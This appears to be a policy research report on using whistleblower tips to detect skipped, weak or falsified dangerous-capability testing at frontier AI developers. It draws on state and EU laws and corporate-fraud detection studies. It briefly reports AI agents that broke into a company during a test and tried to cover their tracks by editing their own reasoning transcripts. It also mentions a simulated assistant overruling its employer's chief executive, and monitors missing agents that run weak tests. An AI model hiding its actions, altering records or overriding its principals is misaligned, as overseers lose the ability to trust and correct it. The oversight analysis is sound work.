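# Whistleblower Tips as a Way to Detect Deficient AI Safety Testing

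## Testing duties for frontier AI and the case for relying on insiders

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing they know of through their work. Governments have long used such reports to find fraud and unsafe practices that inspectors would miss. Since 2025, legislators in the United States and Europe have extended the idea to safety testing of the most capable AI models. Their laws require the companies that build these models to test them for dangerous abilities and describe the results truthfully. The testing happens inside the companies, though, and the authorities mostly see summaries the companies wrote. Many people therefore expect regulators to learn of a skipped or falsified test from an employee.

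These companies are usually called frontier developers. California sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations for a single model, including later fine-tuning. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether such a model could seriously help with acts such as weapons development or cyberattacks, or carry them out itself. Testers may ask the model expert questions about pathogens, have it attack a deliberately vulnerable computer network, or measure whether novices get further with a laboratory plan when it helps them.

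A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, because companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can look much like inability in the results. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes the conditions that European rules consider proper for an evaluation team. The testers should have access to a version of the model with minimal guardrails, if one exists and security allows it, and to documentation that may include training data and earlier results. They also need enough computing power and staff, and the recommended minimum is twenty business days with the model before release.

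### What the four laws require

California acted first with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

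SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", but it does not list tests they must run. The framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties. The company chooses what to promise under each heading. So skipping a test breaks California law mainly when the company had promised the test in its framework or misdescribed what it had done.

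When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

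The ban on misstatements is the prohibition that matters most for deficient testing. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large developer also may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the rule but does not face that fine.

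Outsiders cannot always tell which developers frontier AI rules cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Writing in the same week, Kodama and Chen also included Google and Anthropic among the developers governed by California and EU rules. Coverage depends on how much computing power went into a training run, which companies need not make public.

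New York and Illinois followed the Californian text closely. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three statutes as a common regulatory template with matching definitions and thresholds. New York's governor signed a first version on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item in the framework, while California requires only a description of their approach. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and the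 developers pay its costs.

Illinois added an outside check when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The law is the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company and forbids tying the fee to the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company published, but the company may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company publishes the report, with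 redactions, within 30 days. The act does not require the auditor to repeat any tests.

The European Union regulates testing more directly. Article 55 of its AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A European company that ran no evaluation would therefore be in breach, whatever its own policies promised. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

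Article 55 says little about how good an evaluation has to be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives the detail. Its signatories accept that evaluation should continue throughout a model's life. The code also sets out the working conditions for testers described above and commits signatories to bring in independent external evaluators unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Signing is voluntary. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, and regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the act. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

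All four regimes also require reports of serious incidents. The three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Law | In force | Ordinary deadline for incident reports | Reports go to | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
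| SB 315, Illinois | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Attorney General |
| AI Act, Article 55, EU | August 2, 2025 | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm | European AI Office | European Commission |

The Commission had to wait a year, until August 2, 2026, to use its enforcement powers, which include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, Congress may still override some state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict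 than the bill.

### The argument for relying on insiders

In this report, deficient testing means any assessment that a company skipped, cut short, ran on the wrong version of the model, ran weakly, reported selectively or falsified. An insider is anyone whose work gives them non-public knowledge of a developer's testing, including employees, contractors and outside evaluators. This is a wider group than these laws protect from retaliation. A tip is information about a suspected breach that someone gives to an authority able to investigate it. Complaining to a manager or talking to a newspaper does not count as a tip, though either may lead to action. A detection channel is any route by which a breach becomes known, including tips, audits, incident reports, victims and journalists.

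The case for tips is that a regulator enforcing a ban on false statements about testing has to know what testing was done, and the company under suspicion holds almost all of that knowledge. An inspector would have to examine every developer to find the one that cheated, whereas a tip points to the breach, and the state spends little until it receives one. The California Legislature took this view in its findings, calling whistleblower protections and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The Institute for Law & AI treats the protections as an enforcement mechanism for the transparency duties.

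For tips to do that work, five things have to be true:

1. Deficient testing leaves few traces outside the company.
2. Some people inside know of it.
3. Enough of them will report it.
4. A regulator can tell good tips from bad ones and act on the good ones.
5. No other detection channel does better.

False accounts tend to be exposed when a company runs out of money. Skipped AI safety tests are less reliably exposed, because a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone assessed it, and any harm may come much later, when someone outside the company misuses it. Outsiders can still test a released model themselves, and they can compare a company's transparency report with its framework to see whether a promised assessment is missing.

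The claim that somebody inside knows is the easiest of the five to believe, because an assessment takes staff and computing time and someone has to report the result. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the employees responsible for safety incidents are likely to be the people best placed to judge the risks. But it is easier to know that a test did not happen than that it was inadequate. The engineer who ran it may not know which version the company released, and whoever wrote the public summary may not know how hard the engineer tried, so what each of them knows may look innocent on its own.

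A single report may be enough if it is credible and comes with documents, so the third premise is less demanding than it sounds. But a potential informant in this small, well-paid industry would risk a career, and perhaps a large holding of shares, to report a breach that has so far hurt nobody. The Institute for Law & AI also worries that California's definition of catastrophic risk will deter people from reporting dangers that break no rule, because the threshold is high and difficult to calculate. If no tips arrive, the authority cannot tell whether the companies test well or their staff are afraid to report.

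A regulator can check a tip against the company's report. If the tip claims that the report describes an assessment that never took place, internal records can confirm or refute it. A claim that the assessment was too weak is harder to settle, because it requires expert judgment about what a competent test would have looked like, and the company can answer that its description was reasonable and in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in without a legal violation. It argues that both need access to specialized expertise.

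The last premise compares insiders with other channels, so it could fail even if the other four held. For now, the other channels look weak at detecting deficient testing. Developers must file incident reports when a model has caused serious harm or has deceived its developer outside a test, but a missing assessment does not require one. Developers also write their own transparency reports. Newer channels could change this. Illinois auditors will be able to compare a company's internal records with what it published, and the Commission can ask for the model itself. Neither has to wait for an employee to risk their job. However, the audits do not begin until 2028, and the Commission has held its powers only since August 2026.

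## Kinds of deficient testing and who can see them

Whether anyone inside a company knows that a test was deficient, and whether outsiders could notice, depends on what went wrong. A dangerous capability assessment involves several groups of people. Safety staff choose which abilities to test and what score would count as dangerous. Test engineers take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training, and connect it to whatever it needs, such as a code editor or a simulated company network. They run the tasks, usually several times each, while software stores a transcript of every attempt and a table of scores. Someone compares the scores with the danger threshold, a report writer condenses the result into a few public paragraphs, and executives decide on the release. Contractors may write questions or grade answers, and outside evaluators may test a copy supplied by the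 company.

Companies divide this work differently, so the judgments below about who would know are estimates. In a small team, one person may do several of these jobs and so see more.

### Six ways a test can fall short

Suppose a company promises in its framework to check every new model for help with biological weapons, then releases one without the check. It may argue that the model is only a small update of a tested one. The safety staff who would have run the test know it was skipped, as do the executives who agreed to go ahead and the report writer, who has no results to write up. Proving that the test was skipped is harder, because results missing from a database may be stored elsewhere. An email or launch checklist in which a manager waived the test is much better evidence. Staff who know the framework will probably consider the release a breach, unless they accept the company's argument.

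Some people who write safety reports are well placed to notice deficient testing. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI, said he led the drafting of the company's current framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (quoted on the blog thezvi). Someone in that position knows what the company promised and what results the teams handed in.

Outsiders can find a skipped test by comparing the framework with the transparency report, but only if the company releases the model. For a model kept in-house, California's emergency office sees only the assessments the company chose to make. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan does not work for a developer, so his remark is weaker evidence than an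 employee's account would be.

Teams usually shorten tests to meet a launch date. A team that planned three weeks of work gets five days, so it drops the slowest tasks or the trial with human volunteers. Nearly everyone involved knows, including outside evaluators, who can count the days they had access. The original test plan and the timestamps on the runs would prove it. Yet few of these people would consider it a breach, because software teams routinely cut work to meet deadlines. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. People from those industries might be quicker to see a shortened test as worth reporting.

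The rules do not help much either. The EU's code only recommends the twenty business days that Kodama and Chen cite, and California sets no minimum. The clearest breach comes later, if the company describes the test it planned as the test it ran, and the engineers may never read that description closely.

A company can release a different version from the one it tested without anyone deciding to. Training may continue during testing, so the company releases a later checkpoint than the one its engineers tested. The engineers may also test the model without the web browser or coding tools that customers get. Developers have good reasons to test early, so the mismatch matters only if the later changes could have raised a dangerous capability and the public report does not mention them. The test engineer knows which checkpoint went into the test, and the engineers who prepare the release know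 which one went out. Comparing the identifiers in their logs would show whether they match. Outside evaluators usually cannot tell, because they test whatever copy they receive.

A weak attempt to bring out a capability produces a low score that reflects the testers' effort more than the model's ability. The number of tries alone can change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent try. The chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 5% for one try, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. An engineer who allows one try will probably report that the model failed, even though an attacker who used the same model fifty times would probably get in. Poor tools, too little time or safety training left in place will also lower the score.

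A test's settings and transcripts can show that the attempt was weak, for example through many pages of refusals or a time limit that stopped the model halfway through. Interpreting them takes skill. The working conditions Kodama and Chen list include access to the model's written reasoning and to the numerical activity inside its network, which may help testers tell whether a model is holding back. The engineer who ran the test may not know that better settings exist, and a colleague who does may never see the ones used. Neither is likely to think the law is relevant.

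Selective reporting happens after the testing is over. A team runs the same test five ways and the company publishes only the lowest score, or the company leaves out the one test that went badly. Analysts, report writers, the executives who edited the text and anyone who read an early draft would know. Comparing the report's version history with the full table of scores would prove it. Safety staff would probably object if the missing result changed the conclusion. But the laws allow some redactions, so a report writer who notices that a paragraph was removed may assume that a lawyer had a good reason.

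Outside readers have even less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI has sped up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. An openly disclosed redaction is not selective reporting, but readers could tell that something important was missing only because METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. When a report has no such reviewer, an employee's tip could alert readers to missing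 evidence.

Falsified results are the clearest breach and probably have the fewest witnesses. Someone changes a score, edits a transcript or describes a test that never took place. The person who did it knows, and so does anyone who ordered it or remembers the original numbers. The raw transcripts would prove it if they survive. Computing records could also expose an invented test, because a real one with thousands of attempts uses a measurable amount of processing time. Outsiders who test the released model might get a different score, but the company could attribute the difference to their method.

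| Kind of deficient testing | What outsiders could notice | Who inside would know | What would prove it | Would they see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | A promised test missing from the report; nothing if the model stays in-house | Safety staff, report writer, executives | Framework plus a written waiver; no run in the logs | Probably, if they know the framework |
| Shortened | Little, unless the report gives dates | Almost everyone involved, including outside evaluators | Test plan, timestamps, access dates | Usually not; it looks like ordinary deadline pressure |
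| Different version | Little; perhaps a higher score in their own tests | Test engineers know one half, release engineers the other | Checkpoint identifiers in both logs | Rarely; often nobody knows both halves |
| Weak attempt | Stronger results in their own tests, if guardrails allow | Test engineers; skilled colleagues and outside evaluators who see the settings | Settings, transcripts, a stronger rerun | Rarely; it looks like a difference of method |
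| Selective reporting | Almost nothing | Analysts, report writer, editing executives | Drafts beside the full table of scores | Often, unless they take it for lawful redaction |
| Falsified | Perhaps a score they cannot reproduce | Whoever did it or ordered it; perhaps one or two colleagues | Raw transcripts, edit history, computing records | Yes |

A skipped test that the company had promised looks like the best subject for a tip. Several people know about it, they can point to the broken promise, and an investigator can check the claim without judging the quality of the science. Weak attempts and tests of the wrong version look like the worst subjects, though they may be just as dangerous. The second premise, that some people inside know, is least certain for them.

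### When the team believes in its weak test

Suppose the engineers who allowed one try at the test network did so out of habit. They accurately record a 5% success rate, conclude that the model is far below the danger threshold, and tell the report writer so. The company then publishes that its testing found no dangerous ability to attack networks. Everyone who knows the facts thinks the test was fine, so nobody has a reason to send a tip.

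The person most likely to object is someone close to the testing, perhaps an engineer on another team who knows that fifty tries would give very different results. That engineer's complaint alone would probably fail against the exemption for good-faith statements. It would be much stronger if the engineer or someone else at the company had warned the test team in writing before the release. The regulator could then use internal messages to determine whether the company knew of a serious objection and still described its testing as thorough.

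Experts can disagree about a developer's assessment even when they have seen much of the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data. It also found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

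This dispute is about how far AI speeds up research, which is harder to measure than success on a set of hacking tasks. The disagreement is over a judgment, and no one claims that anyone cheated. Expert opinion also changed quickly. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A team that assumed a modest speedup early in the year could have defended that assumption with a respected forecast. A regulator judging the team in November would need to avoid punishing it for not knowing what everyone learned later.

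### When the flaw lies between two teams

Suppose an evaluation team receives a checkpoint on June 1, tests its hacking ability until June 20 and records a low score. Meanwhile, another team trains the model further on programming problems, including some that involve finding security holes. The company releases the June 25 checkpoint. The report writer has the score from one team and the launch details from the other, and writes that the company tested the model and found little risk.

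Each team's records are correct. The evaluators know that they tested the June 1 copy, and may assume that someone will repeat the test if the model changes much. The training team knows that the model got better at finding security holes, and may assume that the evaluators tested the final copy. To find the flaw, someone has to compare the two checkpoint identifiers and notice what the extra training contained. Even then, they can only suspect that the flaw matters until someone reruns the test and sees whether the June 25 copy scores much higher.

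An engineer who tested a copy from June 1 has little reason to report that to the Attorney General. A regulator that happened to hear from both teams could combine what they knew, but only if its staff knew to ask which checkpoint the company had released. An auditor with access to both logs is better placed to notice a mismatch. A company could also, with little effort, ensure that at least one person would know about a mismatch by requiring the report writer to enter both checkpoint identifiers on the same form.

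### How automation reduces the number of witnesses

In the examples so far, people have done the work themselves. AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now do a growing part of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders who want to do something wrong have always needed other people to carry it out, and those people can refuse or tell someone. Corporate whistleblowers make misconduct riskier for a company by raising the chance that it is caught and punished. If AI systems replace the workers, that check weakens. The report is about seizing political power, and in one of its scenarios AI systems develop autonomous weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow".

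Davidson and colleagues also apply the argument to AI companies. They write that if AI systems replace human developers, there might be little human oversight of development, and executives could alter models without detection. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts, which they considered well beyond the systems of April 2025. Testing could lose witnesses sooner, because an agent only has to be good enough to run the tasks and write up the scores without an engineer watching.

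The clearest figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. OpenAI is moving in the same direction, and its *Research acceleration* describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

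The 26% figure doesn't mean a 26% loss of witnesses, because someone still supervises each task. The index also covers AI research in general, with no separate figure for dangerous capability assessments, and the ratings come from Claude itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records, grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, had Claude study how staff and AI did each kind of task, and had a separate Claude model assign the level of automation.

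Still, safety work does not seem to be exempt from automation. Mint reports that in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI itself. That would be consistent with safety work being more automated than other AI research, although a single week is thin evidence and safety work includes much besides testing.

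If people run the biology test by hand, it might involve a safety researcher, two engineers, an analyst, the report writer and an executive. If AI agents run the tasks, grade the answers and draft the summary, perhaps only a supervisor, the report writer and the executive remain. Of these three, only the supervisor is likely to look at the transcripts, and even the supervisor may read just the summary. If each witness is unlikely to report, halving the number of witnesses cuts the chance that anyone reports by nearly half.

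Automating testing matters less for skipped tests, because people still decide whether to release a model. It matters more for weak attempts, since an agent may choose the settings and no person may ever learn what they were. It could matter most for falsified results. A manager who wanted to change a score used to need the engineer who had seen the real one to keep quiet, but if only an agent has seen it, there may be no one else who could report the change.

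Human review does not currently fill the gap. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Anthropic built this system to catch dangerous behavior by agents, so it would probably not flag an agent that obediently ran a poor test. Human attention was also short in ordinary engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck inside the company.

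Employees can now use versions of the most capable models with few guardrails, but Davidson and colleagues also predict that companies will restrict this access as the models become more dangerous. There are good security reasons to do so, but it would leave fewer employees able to repeat a test out of curiosity and notice that the official score was too low.

The main counterargument is that agents leave better records than people do. Anthropic says that every action its agents take passes through a monitor, whereas an engineer's reasoning may survive only in her memory. A company could therefore have more proof even with fewer witnesses. But the proof is useful only if it is reliable and somebody knows to ask for it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test. Gioino reports that Chan's colleague Sam Manning said those agents had tried to cover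 their tracks and modify transcripts of their own reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to go through the records "super, super unreliable". Where agents can edit their own records, an altered transcript no longer proves that a person falsified it.

The agents themselves might become witnesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic tested something close to this. The researchers made Claude Opus 4.5 an internal assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team, with access to staff messages, to see how it would act if it believed its employer was concealing a serious safety risk. The agent chose to overrule a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. This was a single constructed scenario, and a company that disliked such behavior could try to train it away. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems by default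 have less context than people and are easier to fool, because someone can feed them false information about recent events. For example, an agent cannot notice that a public report is wrong if it never learns what the report claimed.

Outside evaluators are a more promising replacement for the missing witnesses. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would also expand outside access. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators could compare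 the logs of two teams, which few employees have any reason to do. But they would work inside the company on terms it had agreed to. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and an evaluator who found a falsified score would need to know whether similar terms covered a report to a regulator.

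## How much corporate wrongdoing is uncovered by tips

Nobody has counted how often employees report deficient AI testing. Researchers have counted how often they expose corporate fraud, which also happens inside companies and usually has several witnesses. In one large survey of fraud examiners, tips uncovered 43% of the cases. The survey includes only fraud that was detected, so tips catch a smaller share of all fraud.

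### Detection share and detection rate

The detection share of a channel is the fraction of discovered breaches that came to light through it. The detection rate is the fraction of all breaches, known and unknown, that anyone ever finds. Suppose companies commit 100 breaches and the authorities learn of 10, including 4 through tips. The detection share of tips is 40%, but the detection rate is only 10%, and tips uncovered just 4 breaches in 100:

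fraction of all breaches that tips uncover = detection rate × detection share of tips

A survey of known cases measures only the share of detected cases that tips uncovered. If the authorities had learned of 90 breaches, 36 of them through tips, that share would be 40%, however many breaches went undetected.

The share of detected breaches that come from tips can also rise because other channels have become worse. Suppose tips and audits each uncover 10 breaches a year. If the audits stop, the share from tips rises from 50% to 100%, even though employees report no more than before and total discoveries have halved.

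### Who exposes fraud at large companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to establish who first exposed each major fraud at a large American company. They started with 2,171 class action lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so the economists worried less about missing important frauds than about including frivolous suits.

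They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits over misconduct by others, such as the banks that underwrote a share issue. Finally, they dropped 14 cases in which managers could not have known the bad news when they made the statements at issue. The remaining 216 companies almost never admitted wrongdoing, so the sample consists of serious allegations rather than proven frauds.

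For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the events that exposed the wrongdoing. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media had labeled the whistleblower. They credited short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, if bets against the company had risen unusually high before the news broke.

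| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 cases exposed by others than management | Share of all 216 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 12% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 10% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 10% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 5% |
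| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| The company's own management or board | 64 | | 30% |

Employees exposed only about one in six of those 152 frauds, but that was more than any other group outside management. The true figure may be higher, because the count misses employees who secretly tipped off journalists. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raised the journalists' share to 24% and left the employees' share at 17%. Managers and boards usually came forward after a change of leadership or a financial crisis.

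Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. The economists attribute the gap to financial rewards. The government pays for much of American health care, and under the False Claims Act a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The economists also tested other explanations. They found that health care did not have more frivolous suits, that employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose fraud, and that the gap remained after they accounted for the number of management layers in each industry.

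This is good evidence that rewards matter, but the percentages imply only about 20 health care cases, so the 41% comes from fewer than ten employee reports. That figure is also a share of detected frauds, and employees could expose a large part of them even if most health care fraud stays hidden.

The same problem affects the study's finding on legal protection. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who reported fraud and placed new demands on auditors. Employees' share of the cases exposed by someone other than management then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues took this as a sign that the protection had not encouraged people to speak up. But the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. If the auditors' cases are left out, employees exposed about 19% of the rest before the law and 17% after it. Most of the fall could therefore have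 come from auditors exposing more cases while employees reported as often as before.

The sample leaves out all frauds that nobody discovered or that a board stopped before the public heard of them. It also excludes small and foreign companies, and companies without publicly traded shares would be very unlikely to appear in it. Misconduct that did not lower the share price would rarely have led to a suit.

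### What fraud examiners report

The 43% figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that has published its *Report to the Nations* since 1996. For the latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. They had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, from 143 countries and territories.

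Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. The share uncovered by tips barely moves from year to year, and it was 42% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022). Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips therefore uncovered roughly a quarter of the cases (55% of 43%). Another 14% of tips were anonymous, and some of those probably came from employees.

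ACFE uses the word "tip" more broadly than this report does. Most of the whistleblowers in its data told someone inside the organization. Among those who did not use a formal hotline or similar mechanism, 32% told a direct supervisor, which was the most common choice. Telling a supervisor works reasonably well when an employee is stealing from the company, because the company wants its money back. It is less suitable when the company is misleading a regulator, because the supervisor may have helped.

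The survey covers only frauds that people commit against the organization they work for, and 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of its assets. The closest match to a misleading safety report is financial statement fraud, in which someone misstates the organization's results. It made up only 6% of cases and went undetected for a median of 24 months, twice the median for all frauds. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer than those by ordinary employees, with a median of 23 months compared with 8.

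A high share of cases uncovered by tips can be misleading. Tips uncovered 36% of cases in the United States and Canada and 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Employees in the latter region may be more willing to speak up, but other checks may also work less well there. Management review found 9% of its cases, compared with 17% in the United States and Canada.

ACFE's survey misses frauds that nobody found and those that a manager settled quietly without calling an examiner. It includes only cases where the culprit was identified, which may favor tips, since a tip often names someone. It also asks each examiner only for their largest case, and the examiners who chose to answer may not be typical.

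### How much fraud nobody finds

To estimate the detection rate, researchers need a way to learn about frauds that would normally have stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. About one in five large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. After the scandal they all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for whatever Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for frauds like Enron's.

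The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

Their method assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all of it. The detection rate in normal conditions is then a simple ratio:

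detection rate = fraction of other companies caught ÷ fraction of former Andersen clients caught

If, for example, investigators caught 2% of the other companies and 6% of Andersen's clients, the detection rate would be one third.

The result was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections of past accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for shareholder suits over securities fraud, and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions. The economists' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines only auditor-exposed frauds and corrected accounts, which a new auditor was most likely to catch. This estimate implies that about two thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected.

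The comparison would be invalid if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. The economists checked eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups were no longer caught at significantly different rates.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients is much less plausible. If it exposed only 80% of them, a measured ratio of 0.33 would mean a true detection rate of about 0.26. The scandals probably also made people look harder at other companies, which would make the estimate too high as well. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the detection rate. It is based on only 21 frauds exposed by auditors and 168 corrected accounts across both groups.

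Shareholder suits eventually revealed that an average of 3.4% of companies were committing securities fraud in a given year. Dividing by 0.33 gives the economists' estimate that about 10% of large public companies do so each year. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* cites earlier estimates of 10% to 18%, while *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of accounting misstatements, cites estimates of 10% to 22% for misreporting. The figure depends heavily on the definition, and the 2023 study's figure is 41% if every misstatement beyond a clerical error counts.

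The two studies by the same economists can be combined to estimate how much fraud employees expose. Employees were the first to expose 12% of the 216 known cases. That is about 4% of all frauds if 33% are detected, or about 6% if 47% are, the figure for shareholder suits. The calculation is crude, because the samples differ and some employees will have spoken secretly to journalists, but it suggests that employees are the first to expose roughly one large corporate fraud in twenty.

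Many of the others must have had witnesses. Dyck and colleagues argue that few if any frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Those employees either kept quiet or told someone who did nothing.

### The chance that one of several witnesses reports

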